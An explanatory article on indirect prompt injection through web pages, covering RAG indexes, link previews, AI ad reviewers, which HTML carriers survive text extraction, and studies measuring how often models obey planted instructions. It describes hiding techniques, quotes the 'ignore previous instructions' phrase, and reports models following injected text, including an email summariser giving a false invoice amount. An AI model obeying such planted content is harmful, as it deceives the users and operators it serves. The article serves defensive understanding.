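# Indirect prompt injection through web content: retrieval indexes, HTML metadata, and AI review of ads and pages

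## What is indirect prompt injection, and which automated systems does it reach through the web?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker puts instructions into outside content, such as a web page, that the model later reads while doing a task for someone else. If the model follows them, the attacker has changed what the software does without having access to it. A planted instruction is text that someone writes on a page for a model to follow. Its carrier is the place that holds it, such as a comment in the page's code, a meta tag or an ordinary paragraph.

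*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a recruitment example. A company uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate adds hidden text to their CV instructing the model to approve it for interview. The candidate can do this without a login to the company's system, because the company itself gives the CV to the model.

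In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the model's own input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates direct from indirect injection by who attacks and what access they need. A direct attacker is the system's primary user and only needs to be able to send it queries, while an indirect attacker is a third party who needs "resource control", the ability to change a document or page that the model will take in. The direct attacker wants the misbehaviour, whereas an indirect injection often harms the primary user. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the software-security foundation OWASP, defines indirect injection a little more widely, covering outside content that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways, even if nobody had criminal intent. The wider definition is useful because some site owners plant instructions simply to keep scrapers away from their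 text.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early work assumed that the user was the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built a mock assistant that could search, read and send email, and store notes. They also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4. For some of the Bing tests, they put instructions in the HTML comments of a local page and opened it beside the browser's chat sidebar. The chatbot could then give false summaries or coax a user into revealing a name. Bing's filter blocked some requests when a user typed them but not when they were inside a page. These demonstrations used 2023 models, with prepared content in the mock assistant, and the paper gave no success rates. They therefore show that the attack is possible but provide little evidence of how often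 it works. Greshake and colleagues also identified data-processing pipelines that run with "little oversight", such as automated spam detection, as a target, though these got less attention than chatbots at the time.

### Why a model can mistake content for instructions

A developer might build a program that checks advertisements by giving a language model a standing instruction to compare each page with an advertising policy and answer "approve" or "reject". For every submission, the program fetches the advertiser's page, converts it to text and adds that text after the instruction. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and computes a likely continuation. It processes a sentence on the page that reads like a new order from the developer in the same way as the developer's real order. According to NIST, this happens because such models "combine the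 data and instruction channels".

David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. An LLM has no equivalent separation, because "there is only ever 'next token'". David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

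Chat models take their input in labelled parts, with one label for the user's words and another for material that a tool has fetched, but models do not reliably use these labels to identify the source of a passage. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent a passage's source and found that the representation depends on how the passage sounds. If a command on a web page is phrased like a user's request, the model represents it as a user's request, whatever its label. The degree of this confusion, measured before the model produced any output, predicted whether an attack would succeed. One attack inserted forged reasoning, in the style of the model's own, into prompts and tool outputs. It succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, compared with baselines near zero.

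Greshake and colleagues likened processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, but David C thinks comparisons with code injection are dangerous because they lead developers to expect a complete fix. The evidence on compliance seems to favour the comparison with a confused deputy. A database executes every injected command it receives, whereas *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found that models followed planted instructions in only a small minority of trials. Developers can reduce that share through training and clearer labelling. But even a small share is a greater risk in a system that reads pages in bulk, because an attacker gets many attempts and nobody watches each one.

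### RAG, indexes, chunks and embeddings

One large group of exposed systems uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software answers a question by fetching relevant passages from a document store and giving them to a language model together with the question. Facebook's AI research team introduced RAG in 2020. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that RAG is meant to supply recent or specialised facts that the model's training lacked, and so to reduce invented answers.

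The searchable store is the index. A program called an indexer builds it before anyone asks a question. An index built from the web holds copies of page text, so a planted instruction can stay in it after the original page changes or disappears.

A chunk is a passage cut from a document and stored as one entry in the index. Its length is a compromise because too much text obscures the main point, while too little can leave out the context needed to understand it.

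An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A separate model computes embeddings so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as arrows in space. When a question comes in, the system computes its embedding, finds the chunks with the nearest embeddings, usually reorders them with another model, and pastes the best few into the prompt.

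A basic indexer is therefore an odd sort of target. The embedding model turns a planted instruction into numbers like any other text and has no written answer to corrupt. The instruction takes effect later, when a question retrieves its chunk and a language model reads it. The person who receives the resulting answer may never have heard of the page. (An indexer that also has a language model summarise or label each page is exposed at once.)

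### Systems that read pages while nobody is browsing

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by the security company Forcepoint in April 2026, lists as exposed any system that browses and summarises pages, indexes content for RAG, processes metadata or HTML comments automatically, or reviews pages for advertising, search ranking or moderation. Forcepoint sells protection against such pages, and the article claims more than it demonstrates. Sewani writes that all ten of its cases, which are instructions planted on live sites, end in a real-world action, but documents no system that carried one out. The list is still a sound guide to which systems could read a planted instruction. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, adds customer-support bots, security scanners and developer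 tools.

Metadata parsers collect a page's title, description and structured data (machine-readable facts that visitors do not see). Link-preview parsers collect similar information to build the small card that appears when someone shares a link. A parser that copies these fields by fixed rules uses no language model, so injected instructions do not affect it. The risk arises when a language model interprets or rewrites the fields, or when another system passes the copied text to a model and treats it as reliable. One of Sewani's cases used meta tags that imitated the format of social-media preview tags, apparently so that an AI system would treat them as authoritative data.

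AI search uses a language model to read pages and write an answer, a ranking or a recommendation. An AI reviewer uses a language model to read submitted content and return a verdict, such as approve or reject. AI reviewers include ad checkers, moderation tools, the CV screener in David C's example, and models that help to referee academic papers. Unit 42 found a scam page with text aimed at an ad checker, but knew of no confirmed success against a deployed one. Some methods of hiding such text are old. People used white-on-white text to fool search engines 25 years ago, and Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, reports its use in a US court filing.

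| System | What it reads | Who controls that text | What it outputs | Who is harmed | Does anyone see the page? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG indexer | Text of crawled pages and other documents | Site owners, and anyone who can post on their sites | Chunks in an index, which later feed answers | People who ask questions, possibly much later | Nobody at indexing time; the asker sees an answer and perhaps a link |
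| Metadata or link-preview parser | Titles, descriptions, structured data, sometimes comments | Mostly the site owner | A preview card, label or database record | Readers of the preview; operators of systems that reuse the record | Usually nobody before the preview appears |
| Data scraper with an LLM | Product listings, profiles, articles | Site owners, sellers, profile holders | Rows in a dataset | The business that relies on the data | Usually nobody |
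| AI search | Pages fetched for a query or stored earlier | Site owners, sellers, commenters | An answer, ranking or recommendation | Searchers, and competitors whom the answer leaves out | The searcher, if he or she opens the source |
| AI ad reviewer | The advertisement and the page it links to | The advertiser under review | Approve or reject | People who see the ad, and the platform | Possibly a human reviewer; otherwise the public, after approval |
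| Moderation tool | Posts, comments, listings, linked pages | The user under review | Keep, remove or escalate | Other users, and the platform | Other users, often after the verdict |

The column on control matters for defence because the owner of a well-known site may not have written all the text on it, so trusting the site is a weak safeguard. In the collection that Khodayari and colleagues assembled, site operators had planted 78.4% of the instructions. Another 20.1% were in material that a platform hosts for others, such as job postings and marketplace listings, and 1.4% came from user interactions such as comments. They searched for known phrases to build the collection, so the shares may not hold for more carefully worded attacks.

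Text also reaches an AI reviewer differently from how it reaches an index. Greshake and colleagues distinguish passive delivery, in which the attacker publishes text and waits for a system to retrieve it, from active delivery, in which the attacker sends it. A page meant for AI search has to compete with other pages before a model reads it, whereas an advertiser submits the page for review and the platform's procedure guarantees that the model will read it. The advertiser also has an obvious stake in the review's outcome.

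### Acting, misinforming and misjudging

The effect of a planted instruction depends largely on how the surrounding software uses the model's output. If the model can send email, run commands, make payments or change records, the instruction can cause it to do those things. For these systems, David C puts the worst case at whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. RAG assistants without such tools, AI search and preview generators can be made to produce false or misleading text, which a person may believe or another program may store as fact. An AI reviewer limited to fixed answers, such as "approve" or "reject", can be made to return the wrong verdict but not to leak a password.

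Attackers seek more than one of these outcomes. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The scam page that Unit 42 found needed only an ad checker's approval.

Unit 42 rates the bypass of AI content moderation as "high" severity, the same grade as an unauthorised payment, although a moderation model may have no tools at all. Sewani instead judges risk by the model's privileges, writing that an AI which can only summarise is low-risk. Unit 42's grading seems the better guide for automated reviewers, because the risk depends on the privileges of the whole pipeline. The model outputs one word, but ordinary software then publishes the advertisement to a large audience, usually with no further check. For the same reason,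 an injection into a RAG system can cause actions as well as misinformation once someone connects the system's answers to an agent that can make purchases or send messages.

An attacker may also plant an instruction only to stop the model from doing its task, by making it refuse or fill its output with nonsense. NIST classes this as an attack on availability, and Unit 42 rates the milder forms as low severity. In an index or dataset, the damage may be a missing or useless entry. In a review queue, it depends on how the platform handles failed reviews. If the platform publishes whatever the reviewer hasn't rejected, a failed review has the same effect as an approval.

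## How does text that visitors never see reach a language model, and does the model obey it?

A planted instruction can affect a model only if the software that converts the page for the model keeps that instruction. Programs convert web pages in several ways, and each keeps text from some hidden parts of the page and discards text from others. The same page can therefore be harmless to one system and harmful to another.

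Suppose a shop sells a garden bench for £240 on its website. The owner has planted the same mild request in nine places, asking any AI that reads the page to call the bench "award-winning". A visitor sees a photograph, a description, a price and a footer, and could find the request only in the footer. An indexer then fetches the page.

### From the server's reply to the model's input

When the indexer requests a page, the server's reply begins with HTTP headers. These are short labelled lines for the receiving software, stating, for example, that the page is HTML and how long to keep a copy. A site operator can add headers with invented names, which browsers ignore. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions in headers with names such as X-AI and X-LLM, and a few in headers named after a single vendor, such as X-OpenAI. One copy of the bench request is in such a header. Most fetching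 libraries return the headers separately from the page, so this copy reaches a model only if the developer also includes the headers in the prompt.

The page's HTML source follows the headers. It opens with a head section, which holds information for browsers, search engines and other software. The owner has put one copy of the request there, in a meta tag that describes the page. Another copy is in a script tag that lists the bench's name, price and stock level in JSON-LD, a common format for structured data.

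The other six copies are in the body of the page. One is in an HTML comment, a note for developers that browsers don't display. Another is in the photograph's alt text, a description that screen readers read aloud and that browsers show if the image fails to load. A third is in a data attribute, a value that the page's own scripts can read. Two are ordinary paragraphs hidden by the page's styling rules (CSS), which keep one from being displayed and set the other in white text on a white background. The last is a line in the visible footer.

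White-on-white text is one of many ways to hide words with styling. Khodayari and colleagues group the methods into four families: stopping the browser from drawing the text, making it too small or faint to read, placing it outside the area that a visitor sees, and covering it with another element. Site owners often combine several methods. The researchers had to load each page in a browser, wait 30 seconds for its scripts to finish, and inspect the size, colour and position of the element that held the text to tell whether an instruction was visible. They also found a few instructions outside web pages, in files such as the sitemap, a list of addresses that crawlers use to find a site's pages.

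The indexer then turns the reply into a page representation, the form in which the model receives the page. Plain text is the page without its tags, and HTML is the unmodified source. A raw response is the HTML plus the HTTP headers. For a rendered snapshot, a browser loads the page and produces a structured outline of its headings, links, buttons and text. A screenshot is a picture of the loaded page. The table shows the usual result for each copy of the bench request.

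| Carrier | Plain text | HTML | Raw response | Rendered snapshot | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP header | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Meta tag | Usually no | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| JSON-LD | Usually no | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HTML comment | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Image alt text | Usually no | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the image fails to load |
| Data attribute | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
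| Text that the browser does not draw | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually no | No |
| White-on-white text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually yes | No, if the colours match |
| Visible footer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the picture includes the foot of the page |

Tools differ in which hidden text they keep. Converters that produce Markdown, a lightly formatted kind of text, often keep alt text, and some copy the page's title and description into a block above the article. Snapshots vary too, because browsers build them largely from the information they prepare for screen readers, and site owners can include or exclude elements from that information.

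A screenshot leaves out most of the hidden copies, but a system that reads one isn't immune, because the footer is still in the picture and an attacker can put an instruction into an image. *WAInjectBench* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for software that detects injections aimed at web agents, covers attacks of this kind. A person and an extractor can also read different words from the same line, even when no comment or styling rule hides anything. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in PDF files, describes earlier work on malicious fonts, which draw one set of letters on the screen while the underlying characters spell something else.

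### Why extractors drop comments and keep invisible text

Reducing a page to plain text doesn't always remove everything visitors can't see. A common extractor removes the comment but keeps both invisible paragraphs.

An extractor first parses the HTML into a tree. Each tag becomes an element, with attributes such as alt text as its properties, and comments and stretches of text become separate kinds of node. The extractor then collects the text nodes and joins them together. Beautiful Soup, a widely used Python library for reading web pages, does this with get_text(), which its documentation describes as returning all the text in a document as a single string. According to a discussion on Launchpad, which hosts the library's development, the function by default ignores comments, stylesheets and other strings that are not ordinary text. Richardson (2021), who maintains the library, wrote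 in a change note that since version 4.9.0 it has also left out the contents of script tags when extracting text. JSON-LD sits inside a script tag, so the bench page loses that copy too.

An invisible paragraph is a text node like any other, hidden only by a styling rule that the extractor never applies. To apply the rule, the extractor would have to fetch the page's stylesheets, work out which of several conflicting rules governs each element, and calculate where everything falls on the screen. That is much of a browser's work, and a program that converts millions of pages has good reason to avoid it.

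Developers who do use a browser face a similar choice. MDN's *Node*, a reference page for web developers, contrasts two properties that return an element's text. The textContent property includes the text of every element, even scripts and stylesheets. The innerText property takes styling into account and omits hidden elements, but it makes the browser recalculate the layout. A developer could easily choose between them for speed without considering security, even though the choice determines whether the undrawn paragraph reaches the model. Both properties return the white-on-white paragraph, because the browser did draw it.

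Saxton (*Hidden prompts in web content*, 2026) tested these differences on a fake council page about bin collections. He planted six instructions: in an HTML comment, in alt text, in a block the browser does not display, in white text on white, in a one-pixel element, and in a visible note to AI assistants. His extractor removed the comment and the alt text. It kept the other four as ordinary page text, alongside the collection days and the £52 subscription. He had found the same pattern in every text extractor he had tried before, but he ran these tests on his own system and did not intend them as a survey of the market.

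Some deployed tools strip more. *Key Findings for Cascade’s Web Search Behavior, Cascade-interpreted*, by rhyannonjoy, reports that the page fetcher of Cascade, a coding agent, delivered about 25–30% of the raw HTML as text and discarded scripts, styles and metadata. *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, by the same tester, reports no CSS in anything returned by the fetch tool in Claude's API. In Claude Code, a coding assistant that runs the same family of models, CSS had used up the entire allowance for page content. These results rest heavily on the models' own descriptions of what they received, so they are weak evidence about any one product, but they suggest that two tools from one company can give a model very different versions of a page. An operator can check what a particular system passes to its model by logging the exact text that goes into the prompt.

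### How OpenGraph text travels into link previews

The description in the bench page's head section can reach systems that never process the page. Facebook introduced OpenGraph in 2010 as a set of meta tags that supply a page's title, description and picture to other services. When someone pastes the page's address into a chat, the chat company's server fetches the page, reads these tags and builds a preview card. It usually keeps the result to avoid fetching the page again for every reader. The chat company's records then contain the shop owner's text, attached to a message from someone who has probably never looked at the page's source.

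Even if the preview software uses no language model, one may read the request later, for example when an assistant in the chat service summarises the day's messages. If the assistant's prompt includes the preview cards, the request arrives as part of a colleague's message. A filter that removes meta tags from web pages would not catch it, because the assistant's software takes the text from the chat service's database, where it is no longer in a meta tag.

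Khodayari and colleagues found many planted instructions in OpenGraph fields. They suggest that these could work indirectly, through outside programs that collect and reinterpret a page's content, but they did not test any chat or social-media service. The route follows from how link previews work, though an attack would succeed only if a service gave the preview text to a model and the model complied.

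### The 5,200-run experiment

Khodayari and colleagues tested how models respond to planted instructions in four of the five representations, leaving out screenshots. They removed duplicates from the instructions they had collected on the web, chose a random page for each distinct instruction, and drew 100 of those pages at random. They then asked 13 models to summarise each page in each representation. They used Beautiful Soup to produce the plain text and Playwright, a browser-control tool, to produce the snapshots. The researchers read all 5,200 outputs and recorded whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of summarising the page, and whether it had pointed out the instruction.

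The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, a compliance rate of 1.6%. The rate varied a good deal with the representation. The last column of the table below is the published compliance rate divided by the share of runs that finished without an error.

| Representation | Compliance, all runs | Runs that ended in an error | Compliance, completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | about 3.9% |
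| Rendered snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | about 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | about 1.4% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | about 0.3% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the differences to structural cues. HTML can show that a sentence is inside a comment or that a nearby rule hides it from visitors. In plain text, the same sentence looks like any other line on the page. This explanation is plausible and fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the source a model attributes a passage to depends on how the passage is written. But the design of Khodayari and colleagues' study leaves room for other explanations.

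One reason is that some runs failed. HTML and raw responses are much longer than plain text, and some exceeded the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers warn that the low rates partly reflect these failures, since a model that returned an error could not have obeyed anything. Excluding the failed runs closes only a little of the gap, though this correction is rough because errors were most frequent among the small models, which were also the most compliant.

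Length could matter even when a run succeeds. An instruction that makes up a tenth of a short text may be a tiny fraction of the page's full source, so a model could overlook it without recognising it as suspicious. The experiment didn't test plain text as long as the HTML, so it can't separate the effect of cues from that of dilution.

Some of the instructions may not have reached the models at all. The 100 instructions came from all types of carrier, and about half of the instances in the full collection were in HTTP headers, which appear in neither the plain text nor the HTML of a page. The share in the sample may have been much smaller, because it took each distinct instruction once and the headers held many repeats. Beautiful Soup would also have removed any instruction in a comment, an attribute or JSON-LD. Khodayari and colleagues do not report checking how many of the 100 survived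 each conversion, but their compliance rate includes every run. If half were missing from the plain text, for instance, compliance in 3.9% of all runs would mean that models obeyed nearly 8% of the instructions they received.

This problem probably means the central finding is understated rather than false. Beautiful Soup takes its text from the HTML, so any instruction in the plain text was also in the HTML version. Instructions missing from the plain text can't explain why compliance was higher there than on HTML, and their absence may have hidden part of the difference. The comparison with snapshots is less secure because a snapshot usually omits text that the browser does not draw, so the lower compliance rate on snapshots could come partly from their containing fewer instructions.

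Compliance also varied by model. On plain text, the three small models, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), complied in 8.0% of runs, while the other groups averaged between 2.4% and 3.4%. Across all runs, the small models complied in 4.2%. The five medium models and the two closed ones, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, complied in 0.6% of all runs and almost never on anything but plain text.

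The three large models had an overall rate of 1.2%, twice that of the medium ones, so size alone does not explain the results. The large group included Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, while most of the medium group was newer, and the experiment does not separate the effect of size from that of age or training. The result for small models still matters in practice, because their low cost makes them attractive for reading pages in bulk, and some assistants have a small model condense each page before the main model sees it.

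Models pointed out the planted instruction far more often than they followed it. The closed models pointed it out in 25.1% of runs, the medium ones in 20.7%, the large ones in 13.8% and the small ones in 4.8%. These rates also include any runs in which the conversion had removed the instruction. In six runs, a model identified the instruction and complied anyway. Some of these models switched to German or adopted the requested style, and some returned the requested output with a warning about the page, so a warning does not prove that the attack failed.

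These results come from one task. Khodayari and colleagues caution that models could be more or less susceptible in other tasks and longer workflows, and they did not measure whether an altered summary would change what an agent does.

### Tests with purpose-written instructions

Researchers who write their own instructions have reported much higher rates. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) built about 280 pages imitating blogs, news articles, product listings and other common types. Half were clean, and the other half were copies of those pages with one instruction planted in each. They hid each instruction in one of eight places, chosen at random: a comment, a meta description, a script tag, alt text, a label for screen readers, an encoded attribute, a block the browser does not draw, or a fully transparent block.

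They gave Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B IT the full HTML and the visible text of each page and asked for a one-paragraph summary. They judged by hand whether the instruction had changed the summary as intended. Llama 4 Scout followed the instruction on 41 of 140 pages (29%) and Gemma on 22 of 140 (16%). One instruction, placed in a meta tag on a page of customer reviews, told the model to write like a pirate, and it turned a neutral summary into pirate talk without changing anything visible on the page.

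Four of the hiding places accounted for every success.

| Hiding place | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B IT |
|---|---|---|
| Meta description | 17 | 6 |
| HTML comment | 12 | 7 |
| Fully transparent block | 10 | 9 |
| Script tag | 2 | 0 |
| The other four | 0 | 0 |

An even draw would have put 17 or 18 pages in each category, so Llama 4 Scout may have obeyed nearly every instruction in a meta description. It makes sense for a summariser to rely on that field, which normally describes what a page is about. The transparent block worked 19 times across the two models and the undrawn block never did, which is more surprising because both were in the HTML. The way the visible text was extracted may explain the difference. If the extraction worked like innerText, it dropped the undrawn block but kept the transparent one, so the model received the transparent block twice, once in the HTML and once as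 apparently visible text. Verma and Yadav did not test this, and with so few pages per hiding place, the difference could also be partly due to chance.

They also measured how similar in meaning each summary of an injected page was to the summary of its clean twin. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average was 0.70 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.69 for Gemma. These scores are a poor measure of obedience, and the counts made by hand are better evidence. Llama 4 Scout complied almost twice as often as Gemma even though their averages were nearly equal, and the study gives no baseline for how much two summaries of the same clean page differ.

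An email test at Forcepoint produced a more extreme result. Email bodies are often HTML, so the same hiding methods work in them. For *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney built an Outlook add-in that joined a message's headers and HTML body into one string and sent it to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The model's standing instruction was only to summarise the email. Gibney prepared an ordinary invoice email and a second version with a hidden passage. That passage presented other details as the authoritative record, described the visible text as an outdated draft, and directed the summariser to mention neither the notice nor the draft. The recipient saw 537 characters, while the model received 1,009, including the 472 in the hidden passage.

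Gibney wrote down the success criteria before the test. In all ten runs with the hidden passage, the summary gave a false date and the false amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one. It also left out a person's name and a deadline that had appeared in all ten summaries of the clean message. None of the altered summaries mentioned the notice or the conflict between the two versions, so a reader had no reason to check the original.

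In all ten runs, Gibney's message deceived the summariser, so it works reliably on that system. But he used one message, one model and a temperature of 0, which largely removes randomness from the output, so the runs are closer to one observation repeated ten times than to ten independent trials. Gibney acknowledges these limits and that he deliberately left out every recommended safeguard, though he expects other models to behave similarly in a pipeline built this way. The test also doesn't show whether hiding the text affected the model. The model received the passage as HTML text, and the hiding may only have kept the human reader from seeing it.

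Saxton's bin-collection page had the opposite outcome. Six instructions on the page told an AI reader to write a file, run a command, create a task, email his configuration files to an outsider, start another agent, and tell him that the £52 subscription was free. He asked about the bins from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that had the tools for most of these actions. All three runs gave the correct price, listed the four instructions that had arrived as untrusted text, and followed none of them. He then checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents and found none. Saxton does not rely on this result, because another page will use different wording. Three runs are also too few to estimate a rate.

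### Why the rates are so far apart

| Test | Who wrote the instructions | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Site owners and users, for their own purposes | Each of four representations in turn | 81 of 5,200 runs |
| Verma and Yadav | The researchers | Full HTML and visible text together | 41 of 140 pages and 22 of 140 pages |
| Gibney | The researcher | Email headers and HTML in one string | 10 of 10 runs |
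| Saxton | The tester | Extracted text with four of the six instructions | 0 of 3 runs |

Some of this spread comes from differences in the models and in how they received their input. Verma and Yadav, like Gibney, gave their models the HTML that contained the instructions, whereas conversion may have removed an unknown number of the instructions in the 5,200 runs. Differences in the instructions themselves probably explain more of the spread.

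Many instructions on real pages are impossible for a model to carry out while writing a summary. Khodayari and colleagues found demands that the model delete its own training data, run destructive system commands, or play a song billions of times on streaming services. Other texts are mainly copyright claims or orders for scrapers to go away, and it is not obvious what obeying them would look like. By contrast, a researcher designing a test chooses a request that the model can fulfil and that leaves a clear trace in the output, such as pirate talk or a false invoice total.

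Found instructions are also usually easy to recognise. In 99% of cases they try to override the model's task, typically with some version of "ignore previous instructions". That phrase has been the textbook example of the attack since 2022, so developers have had years to train models against it. The pirate instruction left the task in place and changed only the style. Gibney's hidden passage fit the task even more closely, because it contained facts about the invoice, and a summariser is supposed to report the facts in an email. The model could follow it and still appear to be doing what the developer had asked. In the six runs where the model recognised the instruction but obeyed it anyway, two of the behaviours, a change of language and a change of style, were also compatible with writing a summary.

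Saxton's results fit this account only in part. A capable model should easily reject an instruction to send configuration files to a stranger, because it has nothing to do with a question about bins. But the false claim about the free subscription resembled Gibney's false invoice, and it failed as well. The page also contained several blatant instructions, which may have made the false claim easier to detect. The models and the software around them may also have been better at rejecting it. Three runs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

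The amount of competing text probably matters as well. Gibney's hidden passage made up 47% of what the model read. The model's clean summary of Verma and Yadav's customer-reviews page described the reviews as nonsensical phrases of business jargon, so the planted instruction may have been the most meaningful sentence in the input. Real pages are usually longer and have content of their own. *BrowseSafe* (2025), a benchmark for AI browsers, tries to make purpose-written tests more realistic by embedding attacks in HTML with about as much distracting material as real agents meet. Its attacks target actions rather than changes to an output text.

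Site owners who add a line against AI scrapers rarely learn whether any model obeyed it, so they have little basis for improving it. But an attacker with a particular target can privately test many wordings on a similar model and publish only the one that works. Khodayari and colleagues observe that most of the instructions they found were fixed strings, and warn against assuming that such instructions will remain only modestly successful.

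The 5,200 runs give an operator a rough idea of how often a summariser obeys the instructions already on the web. Compliance ranged from 0.2% on raw responses to 3.9% on plain text, where small models reached 8.0%. These rates are a poor guide to the chances of someone who has studied the system and is determined to get a particular answer from it. The purpose-written tests are a better guide to those chances, and their success rates ranged from zero out of three runs to ten out of ten.

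## How common are planted instructions on the web, and whom do they address?

Planted instructions appear on about eight of every million pages of the public web, according to the best estimate so far. Khodayari and colleagues found 12,075 of them on 9,676 pages when they searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. The figure is a minimum, because they could find only the wordings they searched for. Other surveys differ on what the instructions are for and how often visitors can see them, mostly because the researchers looked in different places and counted different things.

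### Searching an archive for known phrases

Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of that month's archive, which covered 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched for fixed phrases because running a machine-learning detector over so much text would have cost too much. They collected phrases from research papers and incident reports, then created variants by substituting words, such as "forget" for "ignore" or "commands" for "instructions", for a total of 3,963 phrases.

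The search produced 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, but most were false alarms, because tutorials, news stories and security blogs quote the same phrases when they explain the attack. The researchers accepted every match in an HTTP header, reasoning that no standard header would contain such words. They grouped the other matches by similarity, read samples from each group, and checked the remaining unclear cases individually. Only about 30% of the matches outside headers were instructions meant for a machine.

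Planted instructions appeared on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one page in 124,000. They appeared on 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000. At that rate, ten million randomly chosen pages would include about 80 with a planted instruction on average, though the actual number in an index would depend heavily on which sites the indexer visited. The rate is of little use to an ad platform, because advertisers choose which pages its reviewer reads.

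The search would have missed instructions in other languages, in images, or in wording unlike the 3,963 phrases. It would also have missed any site that shows its instruction only to AI agents and sends Common Crawl a page without it. Common Crawl contains little social media. It also skips sites whose owners ask crawlers to stay away, so the owners who object most to scraping may be under-represented. Nearly all the instructions in the collection are meant to override the model's task, partly because most of the phrases were chosen to find instructions of that kind.

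The rate of planted instructions was low among the 10,000 most visited domains and rose sharply beyond the first 100,000. Job boards, shops, web hosts and phone companies had higher rates, even when the sites were well known. An AI search service that favours popular sources probably retrieves fewer planted instructions than a crawler that collects everything, unless users ask about jobs or shopping.

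### A few sites account for much of the total

Common Crawl finds most pages through links and site feeds, so it can miss servers that nothing links to. To reach some of these, Khodayari and colleagues ran the same phrases through Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan the internet address by address. That added 3,312 instances, for a total of 15,387 on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The additions help describe the instructions but can't be used to estimate how common they are, because the researchers retrieved only responses that already matched a phrase.

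Most of the instructions are copies of one another. When the researchers grouped texts that differed only in a few words, they got 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of all instances. The most common template, an instruction for the model to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Four of the ten most common templates each appeared on only one host.

The number of people involved may be even smaller than the number of hosts. A template that tells models to return a fixed string indefinitely appeared 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts, and the X-LLM header appeared 1,022 times on 1,017 hosts. Khodayari and colleagues don't connect the two, but such close figures suggest that one operator, or one piece of server software, produced both. If so, that one source accounts for about half the hosts in the collection.

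HTTP headers held 7,887 of the 15,387 instances, or 51%. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) notes that this share is for the combined collection. In Common Crawl alone, it was about 45%. The other instances in the combined collection were in ordinary HTML elements (4,608), structured data (1,996), comments (675) and metadata such as meta tags and page titles (221).

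### What the instructions ask for

Two researchers read the instructions in groups of similar meaning and judged each group's purpose and the kind of system it addressed. One text could have several purposes, so the numbers below add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Instances | Share of all instances | Typical request | Systems addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the system | 8,894 | 58% | Output random numbers or endless repetition | Scrapers, search engines, customer-support and task agents |
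| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 27% | Do not train on or reuse this text | Scrapers, search engines |
| Identify AI readers | 3,096 | 20% | Include a given phrase in the reply | Scrapers, search engines, task agents |
| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% | Do some unrelated task | All of the above, and hiring tools |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 10% | Praise or cite this page, product or person | Search engines, customer-support and hiring tools |
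| Extract secrets | 13 | 0.1% | Reveal the system's own instructions | Customer-support and task agents |

Scrapers and crawlers are the main audience. Many site owners appear to object to companies collecting their text, and use the instructions to spoil the collection or at least complain about it. Other instructions are defensive and help identify bots. For example, an employer can use a line in a job advertisement to tell any AI writing an application to begin with a particular phrase, then discard the applications that do. Forums and sign-up forms use similar lines. A smaller group, 598 instances on 18 hosts, are honeypots, designed to make an AI agent reveal itself by contacting an outside address.

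Because of the overlaps, the two openly defensive purposes cover between 27% and 47% of the collection. The true share may be higher, because Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but an order to return random numbers could come from a vandal, a joker or a writer who doesn't want a model trained on their work. In one of their examples, such an order is followed by a paragraph claiming that anyone who trains on the site gives up their intellectual property.

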